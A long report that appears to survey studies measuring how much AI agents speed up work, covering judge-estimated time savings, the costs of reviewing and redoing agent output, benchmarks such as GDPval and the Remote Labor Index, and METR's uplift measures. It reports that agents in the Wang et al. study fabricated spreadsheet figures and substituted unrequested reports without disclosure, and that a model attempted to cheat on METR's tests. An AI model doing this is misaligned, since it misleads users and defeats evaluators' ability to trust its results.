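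Adding up the whole day and counting overlapping time only once, as Deng did, also removes the need to decide which of several agents had the person's attention. In an experiment with software developers, METR (2026) concluded that its measurements of the time spent on each task were unreliable for people who ran several agents at once.

Deng calls the factor a "soft upper bound" on how much AI speeds these people up, partly because the judge probably overestimates the time without AI. Its estimates were longer than the humans' in most of the 34 comparisons. It tends to count a session as successful when the user quits without complaining, and it can't detect when one session undoes another's work or retries something that failed earlier. The staff are also specialists who would have done their own tasks faster than the generic engineer in the prompt.

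Several staff members also estimated at the end of the day how much faster they had worked, and every estimate was below the judge's central figure for that person. Developers in METR's earlier experiment overestimated how much AI helped them. If people still tend to do so, the judge's figures are too high by more than the difference between the two sets of estimates.

Nobody would have bothered to do some of the tasks by hand, so the estimated hours may also greatly overstate their value.

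The bound for the whole working day is lower still, because people do other things. Deng gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code at a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings, where AI makes no difference. The coding is worth 16 hours of unassisted work and the meetings 4, which makes 20 hours of work in an 8-hour day:

(4 × 4 + 4 × 1) / 8 = 2.5

The bound can be exceeded because the factor for Claude Code doesn't cover other AI tools. If the same researcher cut the meetings to two hours and spent the other two writing with a chatbot at a factor of 10, the overall factor would be (16 + 20 + 2) / 8 = 4.75, which is above the 4 measured for coding. Deng thinks that is unlikely for these seven people.

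The obvious weakness is the sample of seven people at one organisation that studies AI, using one agent for one month. METR doesn't sell an agent, so it has no product to promote. Deng presents the study as a prototype that can distinguish a factor of 1 from one of 10 or 100, and it probably can. But it can't determine whether staff member E's factor of 3.3 should be 2. Random errors largely cancel over thousands of transcripts, but a judge's tendency to overestimate times does not.

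### The same request to a chatbot and an agent

Perplexity runs a chatbot-style search tool, Search, and an agent, Computer, which can write files, run code and operate other applications. To compare the two on the same kinds of request, Yang and three Perplexity colleagues looked for users who had sent almost exactly the same opening request to both products between February and May 2026. They kept pairs that scored above 0.99 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical, so the two requests might differ only in punctuation or line breaks. They also required the agent to have done something beyond research, then drew 10,000 of the remaining pairs at random.

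The logs record how long the software worked, which averaged 26 minutes per session for Computer and 33 seconds for Search, but not how long people worked. Yang's team compared two imagined situations. In one, a person gets an answer from Search and does the rest of the job by hand. In the other, a person gives the whole job to Computer and supervises.

To estimate how long the work would take by hand, the team assigned each of Computer's steps the number of minutes a skilled person would need for it. A new file counted as 15 minutes, an edit to an existing file as 10, a command as 5, a snippet of code as 15, and a click in a web application as half a minute. Web searches and reading counted as zero because Search already does them. If Computer created two files, made six edits, ran ten commands and executed four snippets, the estimate would be 30 + 60 + 50 + 60 = 200 minutes.

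The estimate for Computer adds 10 minutes of human supervision to the agent's running time. The average estimated time was 269 minutes for a person with Search and 36 minutes for a person with Computer, a saving of 87%. With labor valued at typical wages for each field and the agent at $4 to $10 per task, the cost was 94% lower.

The main problem is that the agent's steps determine how much work it appears to save. If Computer gets a file wrong and edits it six more times, the estimate of human work rises by an hour, although the result is no better. Yang's team reports that each extra step widens the gap between the two situations by 2.4 minutes, and takes this as evidence that agents help more with longer tasks. Much of that widening results from the method, because the team calculated the human time from the steps.

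The team responded by estimating the human time in two other ways. In one, it gave a language model only the text of the request and asked how long a skilled professional with Search's answers would need. The average was 227 minutes, which still implies a saving of 84%. The trend with longer tasks also held. The averages were similar, but the estimates for particular fields differed. Programming had the largest saving (12 times) when the team counted the agent's steps, but one of the smallest (5.4 times) when the model estimated the time.

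The team also interviewed 25 active users about tasks they had finished and how they had done such work before. Those who could give figures reported speedups of between 5 and more than 300 times, with a median of about 25. One said that summarizing 1,000 pages used to take two weeks and now took 15 minutes. An advantage of the interviews was that they asked how people had actually worked before, which often wasn't Search followed by hours of manual work. But they relied on memory and on people who liked the product enough to keep using it.

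All three methods estimate the time saved by someone who would have finished the job without the agent. Some users may have wanted only the answer Search gave them and would never have spent the 269 minutes. Others may have sent the same request to Computer because Search's answer was inadequate, in which case the pairs would include unusually many jobs that suit an agent.

Yang regards Search as a cautious baseline because chatbots already save time over working with no AI. That is fair, but it means the factor of about 7 can't be compared directly with Anthropic's factor of 5, which is for a chatbot relative to working without AI.

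The team tested its assumptions by changing them until Computer's advantage disappeared. Computer saved time on average until the team cut the assumed minutes per step to a seventh or raised supervision from 10 minutes to 240. It remained cheaper until they cut the minutes per step to a sixteenth or raised supervision to 260 minutes. These wide margins make it hard to believe that the agent saves no time on jobs that people would otherwise have done by hand.

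They do much less to support the 87% figure. The team changed one assumption at a time, but both could be wrong together. If the estimated minutes per step are double the true figure and supervision takes 30 minutes, the comparison is about 135 minutes against 56, a factor of 2.4. Thirty minutes is plausible, since the average Computer session has 5.3 messages from the user, and 10 minutes would leave less than two to write each one and read the reply. In a newsletter about the study, Yang asks readers to treat the magnitudes as "approximate orders of magnitude".

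To measure quality, the team looked at what users did after each response, such as correcting it, reporting an error or asking again. In sessions with more than one message, it found clear signs of dissatisfaction after 1.3% of the agent's responses and 2.9% of Search's. The best objection from PPC Land, a news site for marketers, is that a user who accepts a polished but wrong document counts as satisfied. People who gave up without sending another message also count as satisfied. The measure therefore tracks complaints, which may be a poor guide to whether the work was right. The team cites interviews in which lawyers, founders and consultants praised the agent's output, but these are opinions from active users of the product.

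The study's other main result is that people used Computer for a wider range of work than Search. According to Yang, 59% of people's requests to Computer were outside their main occupation, compared with 50% of their requests to Search. Requests to Computer also needed expertise in more fields (2.4 on average, compared with 1.7). Half of them asked for something new, such as a report or a program, compared with about a quarter of Search requests. About 23% of requests to Computer involved a work activity that never appeared in the sample of Search requests from the same users.

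Some of this is an artefact of the method. The team inferred each person's occupation from the topics they most often asked Search about, so Search requests were bound to fall within that occupation more often than Computer requests. The 23% comes from sorting 5,000 requests to each product into 18,796 kinds of activity, and two samples of that size would differ somewhat even if people used both products identically. With 37 broad categories instead, almost no activity was unique to Computer. The difference in what people asked each product to make is more convincing. It also makes time savings harder to estimate, because a person who would never have written the program has no real "time without AI" to compare against.

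PPC Land also points out that three of the four researchers work for Perplexity, which supplied the data, and that the study compares only the company's own products. The lead author is at Harvard. The site calls the matching sound and credits the team for its stress tests, which is fair. A vendor's interest is most likely to affect the assumptions the data can't settle, such as allowing 15 minutes for a new file and 10 for supervision. The team published those numbers, so anyone can redo the estimate with different ones.

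### How far can a model be trusted to time a person?

All these studies rely at some point on a model's estimate of how long a human would take. Epoch AI, a research group, adapted Deng's method to look for signs that AI was speeding up the engineers who build OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It took 7,524 pull requests (sets of changes that programmers submit to a project) from Codex's public code and had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimate how long one experienced engineer would need to make each change without AI. Using three models also shows how closely their estimates agree.

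The models' estimates agreed closely on which changes were bigger, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. But on the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the same model usually gives the highest estimate, a researcher could report a factor of 4 or of 10 for identical work, depending on the model chosen. Epoch took the middle estimate for each pull request. In a test on 20 of them, letting the models reason for longer changed the median estimate by about 10%, and then giving them the full code didn't change it further. So the disagreement about scale doesn't seem to come from a lack of reasoning or information.

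Epoch had no record of how long the programmers spent, so it couldn't calculate a time savings factor. Instead, it counted the days on which one of 41 core contributors produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI. The share of such days rose from 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. The 2% figure is uncertain because it represents only two of the 101 days in that quarter, and Epoch treats the estimates as only an upper bound on the time saved.

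*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) instead tested how well models predict their own completion times. The leading models typically guessed four to six times too high, giving human-like durations of up to several minutes for tasks they finished in seconds. One small model overestimated the time for easy tasks and underestimated it for hard ones, the same pattern Anthropic found when Claude estimated how long human work takes. This is only indirect evidence about the judges, because predicting a machine's speed is a different problem from predicting a person's. If models tend to give human durations regardless of who does the task, that may even help them estimate human time.

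Better prompts are one possible remedy. *BRIDGE* (2026), which predicts human completion times from how well AI models do on a task, compares its predictions with direct estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The prompt for those estimates includes reference points of varying difficulty. Reference points could in principle correct a judge's scale, though the ten examples in Anthropic's JIRA test made little difference to its correlations.

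The more reliable remedy is to time people doing the same work without AI. Deng suggests comparing the estimated factor with the speedup from a randomised experiment in which developers do some of their tasks without AI. This would test the scale of the judge's estimates as well as their rank order, and reveal any time spent with AI that the windows miss, such as half an hour reading code.

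## How much of the saving is left after checking and correcting the agent's work?

Users have to read what an agent produces, often correct it, and sometimes throw it away and do the job by hand. Estimates built on usage records mostly leave out this time because they treat the agent's output as finished work. If users have to correct or redo the work often enough, they would have been quicker without the agent.

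### The arithmetic of trying the agent first

Suppose a worker gives every job of a certain kind to an agent, reviews the result, and does the job by hand whenever the result falls short. On average, each job takes:

expected time = delegating + reviewing + (1 − success rate) × time to do it oneself

The worker spends time delegating and reviewing on every job, but redoes the job only when the agent fails. For example, a job might take 60 minutes by hand and 15 minutes to delegate and review.

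| Agent's success rate | Expected time | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 minutes | 4.0 |
| 80% | 15 + 12 = 27 minutes | 2.2 |
| 50% | 15 + 30 = 45 minutes | 1.33 |
| 25% | 15 + 45 = 60 minutes | 1.0 |
| 10% | 15 + 54 = 69 minutes | 0.87 |

The worker breaks even when the agent's success rate equals the time spent delegating and reviewing divided by the time the job takes by hand, which here is 15/60, or 25%. Short jobs are therefore poor candidates for an agent. If a ten-minute job takes six minutes to explain and check, the agent must succeed more than 60% of the time to save any time.

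The formula assumes that the worker starts over after a failure, which is often too pessimistic. If the worker can repair a failed result in 20 minutes, the expected time at 50% success falls from 45 minutes to 25. But finding the fault in someone else's spreadsheet can take longer than building a new one.

A more serious omission is the mistakes that nobody notices. Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time and the worker catches three failures out of four. The worker then redoes 15% of the jobs and misses the mistakes in another 5%. If each missed mistake adds L minutes of work later, the expected time per job is 15 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.05 × L, or 24 + 0.05L. A missed mistake that adds four hours lowers the factor from 2.2 to 1.7, and one that adds twelve hours eliminates the gain. A more careful review would catch more mistakes but take longer.

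A missed mistake may take up the time of people other than the one who used the agent. Suppose the sales analyst skips the 35 minutes of checking and emails out a report with a wrong regional total, and three managers each spend 40 minutes working out why it disagrees with their own figures. A study that timed only the analyst would record the 35 minutes saved but miss the two hours the managers lost.

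Checking and correcting don't necessarily take a smaller share of the time on longer jobs. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a job as a series of decisions, some fraction of which the agent can't guess without being told. The human effort spent specifying, checking and correcting then grows in proportion to the size of the job. A better agent lowers the effort per decision, but a job twice as long still takes twice the effort. Liang acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the model is a way of thinking about the problem and not evidence. Under the model, the pattern should break when a computer can check the output, as when a program comes with good tests, because reviewing may then hardly grow at all.

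### GDPval: 90 times faster, or 1.12

The formula comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI models on professional work that OpenAI published in September 2025. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks, which span 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The tasks call for work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and engineering drawings. On 220 of them, other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human's without being told which was which, taking more than an hour per comparison on average.

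The professionals reported needing an average of 404 minutes per task, and graders took 109 minutes to assess a result. The researchers put these numbers into the formula, with the model's running time in place of the time spent delegating. They also analyzed a second strategy, in which the worker keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough.

| Model | Win rate against the professional | Speedup, ignoring review and failures | One try, then do it by hand | Keep trying |
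|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 worked 90 times faster than the professionals, but a professional who used it and checked its work would have finished only 1.12 times faster. Someone who kept asking GPT-4o for new attempts would have reviewed eight, on average, to get a good one. Both strategies break even at a win rate of about 28%, which is the time needed to run the model and review its work divided by the 404 minutes a professional takes without it. o4-mini's win rate is close to that, so using it would have barely changed the time taken.

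The 1.12 speedup is probably too low for GPT-5, because it treats every result that lost to the professional's as useless. Patwardhan and colleagues had additional graders review the tasks GPT-5 had lost. In only about 29% of the ratings did graders judge the work bad or catastrophic. In nearly half, they judged it acceptable but weaker than the human's, and in the rest they preferred GPT-5's version. A worker who redid only the bad and catastrophic results would have needed about 185 minutes per task, a speedup of 2.2.

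Other simplifications make the estimated saving too high. The tasks came with complete instructions, and the formula leaves out the time it takes to write them. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, omitting details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. The formula also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, as the researchers point out. These include wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud, and they made up about 3% of GPT-5's failures, or roughly one in 55 of all tasks. Given a saving of 219 minutes per task, a single such mistake that got past review and took 200 hours to fix would cancel the savings on all 55.

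Scores have risen a great deal since. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) gives 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and BestHub's *Why GPT‑5.5 Beats Opus 4.7 and Sets a New Global SOTA* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5. If the other numbers stay as they were for GPT-5, a success rate of 84.9% would make the work 2.3 times as fast, and a model that never failed would make it 3.6 times as fast. Redoing failed work took up about two thirds of the expected time with GPT-5. At 84.9% it would take up about a third, and reviewing would take up most of the rest. Further gains on this test would therefore save less time than a faster way of checking the results.

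Vendors have moved on to harder tests. The tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, have no GDPval score but give 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a benchmark built from specialist fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, on which the best model scores 12%. The success rate in the formula depends as much on the jobs as on the model, and no single figure can represent a whole occupation.

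A more direct check is to time experts who use AI on these tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared recorded times for the 220 public tasks with and without AI, counting set-up, prompting, waiting, monitoring, reviewing and correcting. Experts with AI took about 23% less time, a 1.3-fold speedup, well below the 2.3-fold speedup that the formula gives for a strong 2026 model.

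Part of the gap may be time the experts spent improving the quality of their work. The study also ran GLM 5.2, an open model, on the tasks by itself. It matched the AI-assisted experts about half as often as it matched the unassisted ones, which suggests that the assisted work was better. However, an AI judge made those comparisons, and its verdicts agreed with those of human experts in only 23 of the 32 cases the researchers checked. Where GLM 5.2 did match an assisted expert, it finished in about 84% less time, but that figure again excludes time spent checking the result.

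### How often does an agent succeed in real use?

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) estimated success on tasks that users chose themselves, rather than tasks fixed in advance by a benchmark. It used a million chats on Claude's website and a million requests through Claude's API, the interface that businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The report follows up Anthropic's 2025 study of time savings.

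Claude judged each task's success by answering a question about the anonymised transcript. To choose the question's wording, Anthropic compared the answers from several versions with a human researcher's ratings of a small set of chats, whose users had allowed staff to read them by sending feedback. Answers to a simple question matched the researcher's ratings better than answers to an elaborate one. For API requests, Anthropic had to use internal and artificial examples instead.

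By this measure, Claude succeeded in 67% of chats and 49% of API requests. The success rate was 61% for software development and 78% for help with personal life. The API figure may be too low because Claude saw only one prompt and one reply each time and couldn't know whether a later request had fixed the problem. The chat figure may be too high because a transcript ends when the user leaves, whether or not the answer later proved correct. Still, a judge that reads the work finds far more failures than a count of complaints does. Perplexity's logs, for instance, showed signs of dissatisfaction after only 1.3% of its agent's responses.

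Success fell as tasks got longer. API requests succeeded about 60% of the time when the task would take a person under an hour, and about 45% of the time when it would take five hours or more. The fitted line for API requests crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. Success in chats declined more slowly, and the fitted line reaches 50% only when extrapolated to about 19 hours.

METR measures the same thing with a fixed set of mostly software tasks, and reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in Anthropic's data. Anthropic's summary of the report gives two reasons for the difference: people in a chat can split a long job into steps and correct Claude along the way, and they tend to bring tasks that they expect to work. Because of this selection, the 67% is weak evidence of how Claude would do on the rest of someone's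 job. The figure also might not rise with a better model, since people might bring it harder work.

Newer models can complete much longer tasks in METR's tests, but the measurements have become less reliable. METR (2026) estimates a time horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a range from 5 to 40, if it counts attempts to cheat on the tests as failures. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR considers none of its figures for the model robust. A person who accepted the cheated results without checking them closely would face an extreme form of the undetected-error problem. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes capabilities as rising fast and getting harder to measure.

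Anthropic revised its forecast of how much AI could add to US productivity growth by multiplying the time savings on each task (in logarithms) by the task's success rate. The forecast fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 using the chats and 1.0 using the API requests.

Anthropic's correction lowers the estimated speedup less than the redo formula does. The average chat covers work that would take 186 minutes by hand and takes 15.4 minutes with Claude, with a 67% success rate. The uncorrected speedup is a factor of 12, which Anthropic's correction reduces to about 5.3. If the user has to do the whole job by hand after each failure, the expected time is 15.4 + 0.33 × 186, or 77 minutes, and the factor is 2.4. Anthropic's correction fits people who use Claude only for the parts of a job where it works and do the rest themselves from the start, while the redo formula fits people who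 find out afterwards that it failed. Real users are presumably somewhere in between, and some never redo the job because they didn't need it much.

### Handing over a step or the whole job

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), one of the few studies to watch people at work, found that it matters which parts of a job they hand over. The researchers recorded the keystrokes, clicks and screens of 48 freelancers hired through Upwork, with three people doing each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They gave the same tasks to four agent systems: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands.

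The freelancers could use any tools, and about a quarter of them used AI. Most of these used it for a single step, such as asking ChatGPT for logo ideas, and worked 24.3% faster than people without AI. The others handed over the whole task and worked 17.7% slower. They spent their time reading, testing and debugging what the AI had produced, often for longer than the job would have taken by hand.

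About 12 of the 48 freelancers used AI, and only about three handed over a whole task, which is far too few to support a figure of 17.7%. The freelancers also chose how to use AI. Wang and colleagues note that those who handed over everything tended to know less about the task, so they might have been slow anyway, and a person who knows less also takes longer to spot an error.

Checking took so long because the agents failed more often than people and hid some of their failures. On tasks that both completed successfully, agents needed 88.3% less time, but their success rates were between 32.5% and 49.5% lower. One agent that couldn't read scanned bills filled a spreadsheet with plausible amounts it had made up, and didn't mention it. Another couldn't extract numbers from the company reports it had received, so it used reports it found online instead. A reviewer who saw only a tidy spreadsheet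 would have no reason to suspect either problem. Dividing the work differently helped on one data task, where Manus got stuck because it couldn't navigate the folders. When a person fetched the files first, Manus finished the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than the person working alone.

The slowdown probably doesn't hold for the agents of late 2026 on jobs of this size. They fail less often, which by the formula makes it worth handing over more. They may also invent less. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 4.2% on its internal test for hallucination, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The work of reviewing will probably remain, because a person who didn't build the spreadsheet still has to find out whether it is right. Rarer errors don't make that much quicker, and they may tempt people to stop checking. Nobody has repeated the study with current agents and enough people in each group.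 Zeinali and colleagues come closest with their 23%, but they don't separate experts who delegated a step from those who delegated the whole task.

### Freelance projects that someone paid for

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects with known prices. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, there are 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. They represent more than 6,000 hours of work and over $140,000 in fees, or about 25 hours and $600 per project. The agent does the whole project alone. The Decoder explains that human evaluators then compare the result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects where they rate the agent's work at least as good.

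When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By the middle of 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, with better software around the models. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose sixteenfold in 13 months, on work that clients had paid for.

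By the break-even rule, an agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time is worth trying on a 25-hour project only if the client can brief it and check the result in under 40 minutes. At 41.3%, the client can spend up to about ten hours. Briefing and checking will usually take much less than that, so trying the agent first now makes sense for many such projects. The limit is lower if the agent succeeds mostly on short projects, because 41.3% of the projects would then account for less than 41.3% of the hours. GDPval's win rates did fall steadily as tasks got longer.

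These results don't measure a gain for clients, because no client took part. The evaluators checked the work, and nobody counted their time as a cost of using the agent. They also had a professional's finished work to compare with. A client has only the agent's animation or floor plan and must decide whether it is one of the 41% or one of the 59%, perhaps without knowing much about animation or architecture. The projects were self-contained, so somebody had already worked out what was wanted and gathered the files, which is often a large part of the job. Real clients also change their minds, and an agent that produces a good first version may not handle repeated changes well. Finally, the comparison assumes that the client would otherwise have hired the freelancer, but some would have gone without the work.

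OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) looks at whether people use a model more when its benchmark results improve, which is at least closer to whether they find it useful. It compares departments in companies that pay for ChatGPT, and finds that use of the strongest models grew faster where those models had improved more on GDPval. The link is weak, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). That would account for about 12% of the differences in growth, and with so few departments it could easily be chance.

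## Why can time savings be large while the gain in value is small?

Even if a developer knows exactly how long last month's jobs took with an agent and how long they would have taken by hand, the ratio of the two times could greatly exaggerate what the agent is worth. The developer chose those jobs knowing that the agent would make them quick, and would have done different ones without it. Because of this task substitution, "how much faster does AI make you?" has more than one correct answer, depending on which jobs are counted.

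### Three measures of uplift

In a May 2026 note, METR separates three of those answers. Each is an uplift, the factor by which AI raises a person's speed or the value of their work.

Uplift on old tasks is the time a person's jobs took in a typical day before AI, divided by the time the same jobs would take with AI. Uplift on new tasks is the time the person's current jobs would take without AI, divided by the time they take now. Uplift in value compares what a day's work is worth with AI and without it, when the person is free to choose a different mix of jobs in each case.

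METR gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on pull requests (proposed code changes). Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

| | Documents | Pull requests | Hours needed without AI | Hours needed with AI |
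|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before AI | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Day with AI | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

With AI, the engineer does the old tasks in 6 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 8/6, or 33%, and the new tasks in 8 hours instead of 12, an uplift of 12/8, or 50%. The engineer can truthfully claim to do twelve hours' work in eight, but would not have chosen those twelve hours of work without AI.

The gain in value depends on what documents and pull requests are worth together, which METR assumes is the square root of documents × pull requests. Each kind is then worth more when there is more of the other. The old day is worth √(4 × 4) = 4 and the new one √(4 × 8) = 5.66, a gain of 41%.

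The three numbers are close because AI only halved the time one task takes. If a pull request instead takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the old day contains four documents and 0.8 of a pull request, and the new day contains four of each. Uplift is then 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. The larger the speedup, the worse any one of these measures is as an estimate of the others. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value, which fits this pattern.

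### Why the gain in value falls in between

The ordering holds for anyone who divides their time sensibly. With AI, the engineer could finish the old day's work in six hours and spend the other two on more of the same mix, producing a third more of everything. The day the engineer chose must be worth at least as much as that one, so the gain in value is at least 33%.

The reverse argument gives the upper limit. The new day's work would take twelve hours by hand, so before AI the engineer could have done two thirds of it in eight hours. The engineer chose to produce four documents and four pull requests instead, so those must be worth at least two thirds as much as the new day's work. The new day is therefore worth at most 1.5 times the old one.

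Economists use the same reasoning for the cost of living, with prices in place of hours. They can compare what last year's shopping costs at each year's prices, or do the same with this year's shopping. People buy more of whatever has become relatively cheap, so the true change in the cost of living lies between the two results. METR traces the inequality to work Konüs published in 1924.

Both halves of the argument assume that a third more of everything is worth a third more. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) state this condition explicitly in *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to the note, and it can easily be false. If the engineer's company has less and less use for extra output, the value of a day might rise only with the square root of METR's measure. The gain would then be 19%, below the supposed minimum. One way to avoid this problem is to measure the gain by how many hours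 the engineer would need, without AI, to produce something as valuable as the new day. That is 11.3 hours, 41% more than eight, however the company values extra output. The philosopher Toby Ord has criticised METR's assumptions about value. According to the Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, the economists accept that these assumptions are simplifications but reply that the main conclusion holds under broader ones.

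The practical problems are more serious. The argument holds only if people know how much AI speeds up each task, and the developers in METR's early experiment were badly wrong about this. Suppose AI halves the time for documents and does nothing for pull requests, but the engineer believes the opposite and spends one hour on documents and seven on pull requests. The engineer finishes two documents and seven pull requests, which would have taken nine hours by hand. Uplift is 12.5% on new tasks and 33% on old tasks, but the value of the day falls by 6%.

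People also choose work for reasons other than its value. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed its own engineers and researchers, they estimated that 44% of the work they did with Claude was work they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. Avoiding tedious work benefits the worker, but it doesn't move time to the work that matters most to the employer. Others may spend time with an agent now to be good at using it next year, and that time will look wasted in a measure of today's value.

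There is also no natural way to decide what counts as one task. An interactive dashboard could be a new task or a fancier way of doing the old task of looking at the data. The researcher has to choose, and the choice changes the figures for both old and new tasks.

This difficulty lies behind METR's criticism of Anthropic's 2025 study of time savings. Anthropic estimated that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of US work, weighted by wages, and that it made their tasks about five times as fast. A standard approximation, Hulten's theorem, turns that into a productivity gain of 0.11 × ln 5, or roughly 17%. METR thinks this is too high, even though the 11% refers to the tasks of people's existing jobs, which might be expected to make the estimate too low. The fivefold speedup comes from requests that people chose to bring to Claude, such as drafting a memo from supplied material, but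 Anthropic applied it to a whole category of work that also covers invoices, letters and financial statements. If people move towards the quick jobs within a category, a huge speedup on the requests in the logs can produce almost no gain in value.

The Windfall Trust's editors aren't persuaded by METR's argument. They say that chatbots can translate a text or write a memo from start to finish, and that the official task list is already fine-grained. But Anthropic concedes that its categories can't distinguish a report that takes five minutes from one that takes five days, so METR's argument could still hold. Nobody has measured how much of the 17% would disappear.

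### How easily can one kind of work replace another?

Tom Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, an informal draft, gives a formula for the whole gain. Suppose AI makes one kind of work g times as fast, and that work took up a share s of the person's time beforehand. Then:

output with AI / output without AI = [(1 − s) + s × g^(ε − 1)]^(1/(ε − 1))

The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily one kind of work can stand in for another. At zero, the two kinds are useful only in fixed proportions, like car bodies and wheels. At one, people keep dividing their time as before, and the formula simplifies to g^s. METR's engineer is an example of this case, where speeding up half the day twofold gives 2^0.5 = 1.41, and speeding it up fivefold gives 5^0.5 = 2.24. Above one, people move time into the faster work, because doing more of it makes up for doing less of the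 other.

A fivefold speedup on 10% of someone's work is worth anything from 8.7% to 40% as the elasticity goes from zero to two.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if the 10% is the share before AI | Gain if the 10% is the share after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |

In a 40-hour week, the four hours shrink to 0.8, so the same work takes 36.8 hours. Dividing 40 by 36.8 gives 1.087, the 8.7% gain in the first row. With an elasticity of two, the person instead does more of the faster work until it fills about 36% of the week, and output rises by 40%.

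The pattern reverses in the last column. If the elasticity is two and the work takes 10% of someone's time now, it must have taken only about 2% before AI, so speeding it up can't have been worth much. If the elasticity is zero, the same work must have taken 36% before AI, so the saving was large. Usage logs record what people do after AI arrives, while official task lists mostly describe jobs as they were before. A researcher who confuses the share of time before AI with the share after it can overestimate or underestimate the gain by a factor of more than four.

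Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up work that people wouldn't otherwise have spent time on, such as fact checking, literature reviews and charts. In one example from the draft, someone uses ChatGPT to spend five minutes a day on literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. That is nearly 100 times faster, and makes an eight-hour day look like 16 hours of work. By the formula, output rises by only about 5% if the elasticity is one, and about 1% if it is two.

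A researcher who knows the share of time people spent on the affected tasks before and after AI can calculate the elasticity instead of guessing it. If a fivefold speedup raised the share from 10% to 20%, the elasticity is about 1.5 and the gain about 26%. When the earlier share is unknown, Cunningham proposes experiments. For example, a researcher could make people spend a minute on a puzzle before each AI task and see which tasks they drop, since those can't have been worth much.

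### Cadillac tasks

Cunningham compares the effect of AI to making a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota, rather than making every car cheaper. A Toyota buyer who now drives a Cadillac is better off, but by less than the old price difference, which the buyer had always declined to pay. METR therefore calls something a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it quick. The task is worth much less than the hours it would have taken without AI.

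Suppose you want an app to organise your recipes. Writing it by hand would take 40 hours, and you never did, so it must be worth less than 40 hours of your time. With an agent you can make it in one hour, and you do, so it is worth more than one hour. The uplift on this task is 40x, and measuring the gain by hours saved gives 39 hours. But if the app is worth two hours of your time, you gain only one hour.

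Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Earlier tools had made the job quicker, but not by enough to justify the effort. The elasticity formula fits this case poorly because it assumes that people respond smoothly as a task takes less time, whereas this person did not respond to the earlier speedups and then responded strongly. If someone spent no time on a task before AI, the formula also gives a gain of zero for any speedup. For large speedups, Cunningham prefers to trace how much of a task people do as the time it takes falls, and add up the gain along the way.

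In August 2025, 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise, including dashboards, documentation, extra testing and exploratory work. In the company's usage data, 8.6% of coding-agent tasks were small repairs that people normally put off. The 27% is imprecise because the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offered only five answers, from "0-20%" to "80-100%". If the company scored each band at its midpoint, a person who did no such work would count as 10%.

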